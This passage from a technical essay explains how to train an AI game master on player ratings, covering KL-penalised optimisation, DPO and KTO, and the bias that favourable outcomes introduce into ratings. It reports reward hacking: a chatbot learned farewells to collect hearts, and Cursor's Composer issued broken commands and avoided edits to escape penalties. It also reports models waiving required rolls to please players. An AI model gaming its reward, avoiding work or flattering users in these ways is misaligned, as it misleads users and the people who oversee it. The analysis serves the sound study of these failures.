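The sum runs over all possible decisions. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how heavily the difference between them is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may keep producing one high-scoring output. For example, a storyteller trained without the penalty might collapse the same rope bridge in every session.

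The best policy has an exact formula. Take a single situation, so that *x* can drop out of the notation. The task is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Dividing by −β turns this into minimising

Σ π(y) { ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] − r(y)/β }

Now define a new set of probabilities *q*:

q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β = ln q(y) + ln Z. Substituting this into the expression above leaves

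Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / q(y)] − ln Z = KL(π ‖ q) − ln Z

Z doesn't depend on π, so training can lower only the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when π equals *q*. The best new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the model has decided that the leap needs a roll and can word this in two ways. The terse wording is "Roll. You need 12." The explained wording adds that the gap is wide and the far edge is crumbling. Let the reward be the predicted chance of a thumbs-up:

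| | Explained | Terse |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 40% | 60% |
| Reward | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Old probability × exp(reward/β), β = 0.1 | 438.7 | 32.8 |
| New probability, β = 0.1 | 93% | 7% |
| Old probability × exp(reward/β), β = 1 | 0.806 | 0.895 |
| New probability, β = 1 | 47% | 53% |

At β = 1 the terse wording remains more probable, even though players like it less. Moving the explained wording to 93% would raise the average reward from 0.52 to 0.68, a gain of 0.16, but the divergence would be 0.64. The resulting penalty would be four times the gain at β = 1, but only 0.06 at β = 0.1. The formula also keeps a decision at zero probability if it starts there, however much players would have liked it.

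Z is a sum over every possible text, so it can't be computed in practice. Developers instead approximate the optimum by sampling. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the policy generates several decisions for the same logged situation and the reward model scores them all. Training then makes the decisions that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Rejection sampling is a simpler method that keeps only the best-scoring decision and trains the policy to imitate it.

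### Doing without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula in reverse. Rearranging it gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from another in the same situation, so the awkward Z(x) cancels. With *y*₁ as the chosen decision and *y*₂ as the rejected one, the loss becomes

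−ln σ( β ln[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β ln[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

In the worked example, where β = 0.1, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × [ln(0.93/0.40) − ln(0.07/0.60)], or about 0.3, which matches the difference between the original rewards. Training on this loss makes the chosen decision more probable and the rejected one less probable, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. In their tests on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO matched or beat conventional RLHF.

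DPO needs pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method for separate thumbs, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The method starts from the change that training has made to a decision's probability:

d = ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

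The reference point z₀ is KL(π ‖ π₀), the average of *d* over the policy's own decisions. Each rated decision then has a value *v*:

v = λ₊ σ(β(d − z₀)) after a thumbs-up

v = λ₋ σ(β(z₀ − d)) after a thumbs-down

The loss is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ₊ for a thumbs-up and λ₋ for a thumbs-down. These weights set how much approvals and disapprovals count, and β controls how quickly v levels off. To lower the loss, training has to raise an approved decision's probability by more than the policy's average change. If training shifts the whole policy indiscriminately, z₀ rises too and the loss doesn't fall. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each situation in a training batch with a decision from another situation.

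Because σ flattens at both ends, decisions whose probabilities have already moved far have little further effect on training. This limits the damage from accidental ratings, but it can also give too little weight to difficult cases that players rated correctly.

The weights matter when one thumb is much more common than the other. With n₊ approvals and n₋ disapprovals, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping (λ₊n₊)/(λ₋n₋) between 1 and 1.5. A game with 1,000 thumbs-up and 4,000 thumbs-down could set λ₋ to 1 and λ₊ to between 4 and 6. This balances the two groups in training but does not correct selection bias.

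KTO did as well as DPO or better on models from 1 to 30 billion weights. The most relevant test for a game kept only one answer per question, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. KTO trained on the remaining data beat the dataset's reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the result supports only the claim that KTO is about as good as DPO.

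### Choosing a method for a game

A pair has to compare two decisions about the same situation. If two players leap across a chasm, but one has a rope and the other has a broken leg, a thumbs-up from the first and a thumbs-down from the second don't make a pair. A game will collect almost no pairs unless it deliberately asks players to compare options side by side.

| Method | Rating it needs | Best use in a game |
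|---|---|---|
| KTO | One thumb on one decision | A first attempt by a small studio |
| Reward model fitted to thumbs, then training with a KL penalty | One thumb on one decision | A large game with many unrated situations in its log |
| DPO, or a Bradley-Terry reward model | A choice between two decisions in the same situation | Two narrations of one ruling, or rulings compared by experienced game masters |

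KTO is the natural starting point. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend it for data with unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it needs no second model. Developers still build on it. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to programming.

A reward model is worth building when players leave most decisions unrated. KTO usually learns only from rated decisions made by an earlier version of the model. With a reward model, the developer can take any situation in the log, generate new rulings for it and score them all, without waiting for the situation to come up again in play. The drawback is that training will also push the model toward any ruling that the reward model scores too highly. KTO avoids this problem because it doesn't use a separate reward model, but it learns whatever bias is in the players' ratings.

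DPO fits rulings better than methods that train on thumbs ratings if the studio makes the pairs itself. After a thumbs-down, an experienced game master can compare the original ruling with a newly generated one and pick the one that follows the game's rules. The player's rating then only flags a ruling for review, and the game master decides which ruling the model is trained to prefer. Even a few such pairs can help. Nie and colleagues used DPO on a small dataset to patch urgent safety and style problems.

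### One ruling or a whole session

All of these formulas treat a decision as if nothing followed from it. In a game, a free success at the chasm may please the player now and remove the danger from the next half hour. Reinforcement learning handles this by adding up later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the current decision, *r*₂ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose that allowing the leap outright earns 0.8 now and 0.5 on each of the next three turns, while calling for a roll earns 0.5 now and 0.7 on each of the next three. With γ = 0, only the current ruling counts, and allowing the leap scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.5. With γ = 0.5, it still scores higher, by 1.24 to 1.11. With γ = 0.9, calling for a roll scores higher, by 2.21 to 2.02.

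A studio could also train on one rating for the whole session. This rating includes every delayed effect, but it takes far more data to judge any one kind of ruling. Suppose half of all sessions get a thumbs-up and a certain way of ruling on leaps raises this by two percentage points. By a standard sample-size calculation, the studio would need about 10,000 rated sessions with each way of ruling to detect the difference reliably. If the same change raised approval of the ruling itself by 20 points, about 100 ratings of each would be enough.

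Training language models to solve mathematics problems raises the same choice. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models, which are trained on whether the final answer was right, from process reward models, which are trained on a label for each step. An outcome label applies to the whole solution, including any mistakes, just as a session rating would reward a bad ruling in an otherwise enjoyable evening. *Step-KTO* (2025) uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback on both the steps and the final answer, and a game could do the same with rulings and sessions.

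Later turns are harder to train on because, when the policy generates a new ruling for a logged situation, the log contains only what the player did after the old one. The developer must either simulate the player's next moves, which can introduce errors, or try the new ruling on real players. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem by training only the next reply and keeping the earlier conversation fixed. They found that the conversations had to be recent. In a live test, a model trained on conversations with the latest version scored 10.6% higher on their measure of how much people used the product than a model trained on conversations with earlier versions.

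The narrow approach is mostly right for rulings, since whether a wide chasm calls for a roll doesn't depend on how the session ends. Storytelling depends much more on later turns. Introducing a stranger with a lantern may earn no reward at first but make the session much better three scenes later. A studio could therefore reward each ruling separately, based partly on the written rules, and use session ratings only for story choices.

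### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

The fullest published account of training on live reactions is Han and colleagues' study of Meta AI, a general chatbot. Users could press and hold a message to add a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether people stayed. Users whose share of hearted messages on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the product may have given more hearts.

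They built a training set of one million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and over-represented messages with hearts so that they made up 10% of the set. They then used cross-entropy loss to train a reward model, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, to predict whether a message had a heart, counting every message without one as a 0. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* warns against this kind of labelling, because users who leave no rating don't necessarily dislike the message. Even so, the reward model would score a message with a heart above one without about 85% of the time in later conversations.

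It also predicted differences between whole models. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. None of the ten had been trained directly on the heart score, so these results don't show whether the prediction would still hold for a model that had.

The researchers then trained three versions of a model with 70 billion weights. All three used a reward for helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 and one for safety with a weight of 0.3, both learned from annotators, plus a KL penalty. Only the weight on hearts differed. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and training used the best-scoring one. Each run took 256 high-end graphics processors one to two days, well beyond the means of most game studios. The live test then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, with at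 least a million prompts for each:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain is uncertain, and the larger one much less so. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to nearly 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the test randomised users, who each send several prompts.

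The paper's opening summary reports gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its results don't support that last claim. Helpfulness fell in both trained versions, and fell more in the one with the 28% gain. The paper puts the losses at 4% and 16%, but it measures helpfulness with a Bradley-Terry score, which has no natural zero, so the percentages mean little beyond showing the direction of the change.

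Part of the safety problem arose because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the reward model gave valid refusals low scores. The researchers used a safety classifier to filter these cases out of its training data, but this made little difference, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. A game master also has to refuse some things, such as a player's claim that the dragon has exploded. A reward model trained on players' approval would need a similar counterweight, and the game's written rules are the obvious choice.

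The clearest case of reward hacking was the sign-off "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and training then taught the chatbot to say goodbye. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In others, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn to users who typed gibberish. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version seems to show it too. Its use of "bye" nearly tripled, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

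Players may save their thumbs-up for the end of an adventure. An AI game master trained on those ratings could start ending scenes too early, for example by having the villain surrender while the player is still exploring. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding heart reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two together. For a game master, that would mean counting player approval only for rulings that follow the rules.

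Among the most common uses, hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which is promising for a game. But the replies had mainly become more cheerful, and the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. A studio that copied the method could reasonably expect warmer narration but would have no reason to expect better rulings.

### Production systems in 2026

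Meta's later work on role-play characters relied less on direct reactions. Nie and colleagues trained reward models to predict thumbs, hearts and whether the user would continue, but took their main reward from annotators' comparisons. They used predicted thumbs-up and continuation only as extra scores when choosing which replies the model should imitate, and gave four reasons for not training on predicted reactions directly:

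- Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the answer that followed, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up clustered at the end of conversations, among thanks and goodnights.
- Some kinds of conversation drew far more positive reactions than others, so the reward model could score well by recognising the kind.
- Satisfaction with earlier turns affected the score for the latest reply.

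All four would apply to a game master. The third is a particular danger because players might rate a triumphant battle and a tense negotiation very differently, even if the rulings were equally good.

Even rewards based on annotators' choices can fail if training optimizes them too far. For the twelfth version of the characters, the reward model scored the new replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on real users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team then capped a new version's win rate under the reward model at 65%, and later versions did better. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use in week-long A/B tests. However, use measures time spent with the characters, and a good game master may sometimes end a session early.

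The software company Cursor runs a much faster loop for its programming model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, retrains the model and tests it before release, as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of DS dates the account to March 2026. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Frequent updates help because the model learns from reactions to its own recent decisions. But Cursor finds the signal noisy even with billions of tokens per cycle, so a game with a few hundred thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings a day would have to wait much longer between updates.

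The loop also failed in two instructive ways. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer issued a malformed command. Because a discarded example couldn't earn a bad reward, the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell until the team changed the reward. A game master could similarly learn to ask "Are you sure you want to leap?" whenever a ruling might prove unpopular. To catch this, a studio would have to track how often the model makes a ruling, as well as how players rate its rulings.

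Code editors provide an easier training signal than games do. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that needs no reward model. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion counts as success, and ignoring it for ten seconds or editing something else counts as failure, so every suggestion gets a label. A player who carries on after a ruling has neither accepted nor rejected it in that sense, because the game offers no other way to continue.

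Players' typed comments may be a better substitute. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that training on customers' behaviour improved recommendations, while training on their typed corrections improved how the agent handled their concerns. Training on behaviour first and then on corrections worked best. In a game, a typed complaint about a forgotten rope could serve as the correction, if the developer checks it against the game state before training on it.

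## Players rate rulings that help them more highly

A player whose character lands safely across the chasm is more likely to press thumbs-up than one whose character falls, even if both rulings follow the rules. Outcome favourability (how much a decision benefits the person rating it) consistently raises the ratings of helpful rulings and lowers those of harmful ones, so averaging more ratings does not reduce the bias. Accidental presses, by contrast, affect helpful and harmful rulings alike, so with enough ratings they make two models harder to tell apart but rarely change which one scores higher.

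### How honest ratings can favour the worse referee

The numbers in this example are invented. They give the chance that a player presses thumbs-up after each kind of ruling:

| | Correct ruling | Wrong ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the player | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hurts the player | 0.4 | 0.1 |

These players do care about the rules, since they approve of correct rulings more often than incorrect ones, whether the ruling helps or hurts them. Suppose the correct ruling helps the player in half of all situations and hurts them in the other half. A model that always rules correctly averages (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. A model that always rules for the player is wrong half the time but averages (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80.

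The lenient model gains its lead in situations where the character should fall. In these, players rate the correct ruling 0.4 and the wrong one 0.7. Correctness raises their ratings by 0.2 or 0.3, but a good result raises them by 0.5 or 0.6.

With 100 ratings of each model, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points. With 10,000 of each, the margin is about 1.2 points, and the developer can be almost certain that players give higher ratings to the model that ignores the rules.

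Training can turn a small bias towards the player into a large one. If a model wrongly helps the player in 10% of the situations that call for a harmful ruling, that share rises to 69% under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, assuming β = 0.1 and rewards of 0.7 for helping and 0.4 for the harmful ruling.

### Subtracting the average for each outcome

One correction is to compare each ruling only with others that had the same effect on the player. If the log contains equal numbers of all four kinds, helpful rulings average 0.80 and harmful ones 0.25. Subtracting those averages gives:

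| | Correct ruling | Wrong ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the player | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Hurts the player | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The model that always rules correctly now gets an average reward of 0.125, and the one that always rules in the player's favor averages 0. With these rewards, the same training would cut the share of rulings that wrongly help the player from 10% to about 1%.

The developer would fit a reward model to the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then subtract the averages from its rewards before training the policy. KTO has no separate reward to adjust, but a developer using it could balance the weight of the two ratings within each outcome instead of across the whole dataset.

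The four kinds of ruling don't need to be equally common. If nine rulings in ten are correct, the averages become 0.88 and 0.37, and a correct fall still scores 0.21 above a wrong landing, compared with 0.25 before. The other assumptions are harder to satisfy:

- **Players have to prefer correct rulings within each outcome.** If they can't see the hidden archer, they may rate correct and wrong falls the same, and subtracting the average leaves nothing to learn from.
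- **The categories have to be fine enough.** "Hurts the player" covers both a sprained ankle and a death. If a correct death earns 0.2 and a wrongly softened injury earns 0.35, subtracting 0.25 from both still rewards the softer ruling.
- **The situations have to be comparable.** If most helpful rulings come in exciting battles, their average includes the excitement, and the correction will undervalue a helpful ruling in a quiet scene.

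A developer can test the first assumption on the sample of rulings that an experienced game master has graded, by checking whether correct rulings earn more thumbs-up than wrong ones with the same outcome. The sample may need to be larger than the 200 rulings suggested earlier, since wrong rulings that hurt the player may be very rare.

### Evidence from algorithms, classrooms and games

An experiment outside games gives the clearest evidence that people confuse a good result with a fair process. For *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. They described an algorithm that would award the site's Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read about the algorithm and its error rates, guessed whether they would pass,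 and submitted an ID so that the algorithm could supposedly check their record. The researchers actually assigned passes and fails at random.

The analysis covered 579 workers. Those who failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26). Reading that the algorithm made far more errors for certain groups, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, lowered ratings by only 0.41 points. Even workers who had expected to fail gave lower ratings when they did.

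The results were random, so a better process can't explain why people who passed gave higher ratings. The size of the effect may not carry over to games, where players expect to fail sometimes and usually have less at stake than their income. A studio can measure the effect in its own game with the dice check described earlier. If players approve of "You need 12" 75% of the time after a successful roll and 35% after a failed one, the 40-point difference comes from the result of the roll rather than the ruling.

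*For me or against me?*, a set of six experiments with 2,794 participants, found that people saw an unfavourable decision as fairer when an AI rather than a human had made it. An AI game master might therefore provoke less resentment than a human one, but players would still rate its helpful rulings more highly than its harmful ones.

Universities have argued about a similar problem for decades, because students rate the teachers who grade them. HSDSLab's *Can professors buy student evaluation?* (2020) reports that, in four years of data from two Hungarian universities, a grade one step higher led a student to score the instructor about 0.2 to 0.4 higher. Because good teaching could produce both high grades and high ratings, much of the research is about separating the effect of teaching from the effect of lenient grading.

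For *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings* (1997), Greenwald and Gillmore asked students in 66 courses at the University of Washington to rate the legibility of the instructor's handwriting, the audibility of the instructor's voice and the quality of the classroom equipment, none of which should depend on grades. Within the same class, students who expected higher grades rated all three more highly, though the effect was smaller than on overall course ratings. A player who has just fallen into the chasm could similarly mark down the narration, so separate buttons for the ruling and the narration won't fully separate the two judgements.

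Greenwald and Gillmore also found that students reported doing less work in courses where they expected higher grades, which is hard to explain if the high grades came from greater effort. They estimated that an instructor whose grading went from one standard deviation stricter than the university's average to one standard deviation more lenient could rise from the 31st percentile of ratings to the 69th. Critics objected that they had inferred a cause from a correlation, and that expected grades don't measure leniency.

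Later work partly answers that objection. *Students' Grade Satisfaction Influences Evaluations of Teaching* (Kogan, Genetin and colleagues) analysed 19,000 evaluations from 700 course sections, comparing students within a course and the same student across courses. Teaching quality, workload, strict grading and students' choice of courses could not explain the link between grades and ratings, and satisfaction with the grade appeared to be an important cause. But *Can you buy pedagogy?* (Garrouste and Le Saout, 2019), which used seven years of data from almost 100 courses at a French institution, found that better grades raised ratings only slightly.

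Greenwald and Gillmore recommended a statistical correction much like the subtraction above. When they adjusted real ratings for grading policy and class size, about a tenth of courses moved up or down by more than three deciles (tenths of the ranking). In *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, Boring, Ottoboni and Stark argue that no such correction can work, because the bias depends on too many factors. Their main dataset contained 23,001 evaluations of 379 instructors, and they found the ratings more sensitive to grade expectations and students' gender bias than to effective teaching.

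Ratings are easier to correct in a game than at a university, because the game's log records the dice, the rule and what happened to the character, while a university rarely knows what grade a student deserved. The objection still applies to anything the log leaves out, such as how attached a player was to a character who died.

Players of strategy games have shown the same bias. In a 2010 talk, Sid Meier, the designer of Civilization, described how players reacted to the odds in Civilization Revolution. According to *The Psychology of Game Design*, a report of the talk, players complained when they lost a battle with odds of 3 to 1 in their favour, which should happen one time in four, but not when they won with the same odds against them. They also misjudged the odds, accepting a loss at 2 to 1 but not at 20 to 10. Tom's Hardware's *GDC 2010, Day 3* reports that the developers quietly made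 3 to 1 stronger than it looked. A model trained on ratings could learn to bend the odds in the same way without anyone at the studio deciding that it should.

### Models that already lean towards the player

Ratings that reward leniency would do more harm to a model that starts out too lenient than to one that starts out too strict, and the July 2026 Call of Cthulhu benchmark suggests that most models start out too lenient. Chen and colleagues instructed 22 models to call for a roll whenever there was meaningful risk, but the models waived about one required roll in ten and almost never called for an unnecessary one.

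The players' statements were the kind of thing people say at a table, with no threats or hidden commands. Claiming to be an expert climber raised the average error rate from 3.63% to 9.58%, and playing down the danger raised it to 6.78%. The most effective statements gave a plausible reason that didn't remove the risk, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. GPT-5.4 erred on 8.33% of plain statements and 43.14% of statements with such a reason. The two models built for extended reasoning did no better than the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 had an overall error rate of only 3.11%, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a different model.

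The finding that models rarely ask for needless rolls is less certain than the finding that they are lenient, because only 768 of the statements described actions that needed no roll, and all of those were routine physical or investigative tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect that models go along with players because training rewarded them for pleasing users (sycophancy), but the benchmark didn't test the cause.

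Because of this imbalance, a studio's log will contain many undeserved successes, each of which may earn a thumbs-up, and hardly any cases where the model was too strict. Training on these ratings could make the model even more lenient.

### What players want on reflection

Some players don't simply want to succeed, and have complained about lenient models. *Wayfarer-12B*, a public description of one of AI Dungeon's models, reports that players told Latitude, the company behind the game, "over and over" that modern models were too nice and never let them fail or die. Latitude blamed RLHF for training models away from violence and conflict, and built the Wayfarer models to be harsher.

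Latitude fine-tuned the first Wayfarer on simulated play. One language model narrated published AI Dungeon scenarios while another played them in five different styles. Neither could see the other's underlying logic, so the simulated player could surprise the narrator. Each adventure ran until it reached about 8,000 tokens or the main character died. The training data mixed these adventures with other role-play, and had a pessimistic tone and frequent failure.

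Latitude reports that players reacted even more positively than it had expected. This is a developer's account of its own product, without figures or a comparison group, and the people who complained may not have been typical players. Latitude treated the complaints as a description of the game that players wanted, and built training data to match it. Thumbs-up ratings on each ruling could have favored more lenient rulings instead, since the same players might have disliked many of the individual deaths.

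Research on failure in games supports the idea that players want both things. *Fear of Failing?* (Juul, 2009) examines the contradiction between wanting to win and wanting a game that isn't too easy. In one study, which Destructoid reported from a talk by Juul, people who finished the game without failing and people who never finished it both rated it 4 out of 10. Those who lost some lives but finished rated it one point higher. Juul's interviews suggested that failure had made them rethink their strategy. The players weren't assigned to fail or succeed, though, so differences in skill or patience could also have affected the scores.

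An extract from Juul's later book, published by Salon (2013), describes the same conflict in one player. Juul finished the puzzle game Meteos on the first attempt without failing once, was angry about it, and didn't play it again for more than a year. Every decision in that session favored Juul, so a thumbs-up button might have recorded the session as a success.

A player's momentary preference is what they want when a ruling is made, and their considered preference is what they want when they think about the game as a whole. Ratings of single rulings mostly record momentary preferences. Complaints and interviews record more of players' considered preferences, but they are distorted in other ways. People may like to think of themselves as tougher than they are, and someone who quit in anger after losing a character may never fill in a survey. When the two kinds of preference conflict, a developer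 shouldn't assume the considered one is always right.

Designers can use players' considered preferences, without guessing at them, by letting players choose how harsh the game will be. AI Dungeon, for example, offers a choice of AI models, which it describes in *AI Models and their Differences*. Wayfarer Small 2 specialises in injury and harsh consequences, and Harbinger in stories that could end at any turn. Hearthfire suits quieter stories, such as running a coffee shop. According to AI Dungeon, many paying users choose Wayfarer Small for its higher stakes, even though it is also available free.

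The strongest reason to let players choose between a deadly and a gentle mode is that they choose before they know which rulings the mode will affect. Their choice of a deadly game is therefore better evidence of what they want than a later thumbs-down on a ruling. The choice also allows for differences in taste and gives the studio a standard for checking rulings. For example, reducing the harm from a fall is an error in deadly mode but may be allowed in gentle mode.

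A mode setting won't correct the ratings by itself, because players in gentle mode can still give high ratings to rulings that are more lenient than the mode allows. A player who can switch modes while their character is falling will be tempted to do so. The game could fix the mode for a session, or ask everyone at a shared table to agree on it first. Ratings from different modes also come from different kinds of players, so a higher approval rate in gentle mode wouldn't show that its rulings were better.

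### Changing who rates, when and about what

Spectators have no character to lose, which makes them similar to independent markers in teaching. *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects* (McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues, 2004) reports that supervisors' marks on 399 projects by medical students differed from other markers' by about half a grade, despite a detailed marking sheet. A game could show a ruling from one table to a player at another, with the rule and the relevant game state but without the result of the dice. Live audiences are less suitable because viewers may be fans of the player or may enjoy watching someone fail. Outside raters also miss the forty turns of build-up, so they are more useful for judging rulings than storytelling.

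In a contest between two players, a ruling usually helps one and hurts the other. If both rate it, the benefit to one offsets the cost to the other. The invented figures from earlier give:

| | Player the ruling helps | Player the ruling hurts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ruling | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Wrong ruling | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |

The correct ruling scores higher, and the developer doesn't have to estimate the average rating for each outcome. The method needs ratings from both players, since a model trained on ratings from only one of them can learn to favour that player. It can also fail when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a correct ruling kills a character and gets 0.9 from the attacker and 0.05 from the victim, while a wrong ruling that spares the character gets 0.3 and 0.8. The wrong ruling then has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.475. The method also doesn't work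 in most single-player games, because a bandit controlled by the model can't rate the rulings.

The timing of a rating matters because players can't react to a result they haven't seen. In Lin's experiment in *A Closer Look at the Relationship between Grades and Teacher Evaluation*, one group of students took a midterm exam before rating their professor and the other didn't. Grades were significantly associated with ratings only in the group that had already received a mark. *The DUET Experiment* describes a design at Duke University in which first-year students rated the same courses before and after receiving their final grades. A game could likewise ask whether a target of 12 is fair before rolling the dice, and ask some players again after the result. The luck of the roll wouldn't affect the first answer, though the player would still prefer not to have to roll. Asking often would spoil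 the suspense, so a studio should do this only for a small sample.

Ratings collected later are less reliable. Garrouste and Le Saout found that students gave lower ratings after the exam and higher ones after receiving their grades. A player asked the next morning may be calmer about the fall, but may also have forgotten the ruling or be judging it by how the session ended. Even a rating of a whole course can miss its lasting effects. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied students randomly assigned to professors and found that ratings predicted achievement in the current course but were poor predictors of it in later ones.

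Asking "Was this fair?" instead of "Did you like this?" seems to help very little. Wang and colleagues asked about fairness, and the result still moved the answers by a full point. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) found that researchers rating reviews of their own papers scored those recommending acceptance about 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than those recommending rejection. The gap also appeared on specific criteria, including how well the reviewer understood the paper. Kogan and colleagues randomly chose some students to remind to focus on teaching and learning, and stressed that the ratings could affect instructors' careers. Neither message weakened the link between grades and ratings.

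More specific questions might work better if the developer can check the answers against the game state. For example, the game could ask, "Did this ruling overlook something your character had?" An accurate complaint is valid however much the player wanted a different ruling.

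## Random error and disagreement among players

Two players can fall into the same chasm under the same ruling and rate that ruling differently. One of them may have pressed the wrong button, or they may want different things from the game. In both cases, the log contains one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. Collecting more ratings averages out slips but not differences in taste, and a model trained on the average may suit neither player.

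### What random slips cost

Let *p* be the share of players who really approve of a ruling, and let *e* be the share of ratings that come out flipped, whatever the player thinks. A thumbs-up comes either from an approving player who pressed the right button or from a disapproving one who slipped, so the observed share is

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

With *e* = 0.2, a ruling approved by 60% of players gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 56% thumbs-up, while one approved by 50% still gets 50%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to six. The number of ratings needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the developer needs (10/6)², or about 2.8 times as many. A standard sample-size calculation gives about 1,080 ratings of each ruling instead of 385.

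| Share of ratings flipped | A true 10-point gap looks like | Ratings needed, compared with no slips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 6 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 4 points | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 2 points | 25 times |

The better ruling still leads as long as *e* is below 0.5. A developer who knows *e* can calculate the true share *p* from the observed share *p′*, since *p* = (*p′* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). But dividing by 1 − 2*e* enlarges the margin of error by the same factor as the gap, so the correction doesn't reduce the number of ratings required.

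*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training. In one test, noise changed the results of 33.6% of 300,000 simulated comparisons. The data still followed the trend that the paper's theory predicts, though slightly less closely, and the paper suggests that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

### Asking the same player twice

A studio can estimate *e* by asking players to rate the same ruling twice. If their opinions haven't changed and slips are independent, the two answers will differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which has a probability of 2e(1 − e). At *e* = 0.2, that is 32%. Players who remember their first answer will probably repeat it, so the second question should come at least a few days later. Repeats also help separate slips from differences in taste. If two players disagree but each gives the same answer both times,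 they probably hold different views.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of check to PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In 683 cases, one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 19.9% of those cases the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

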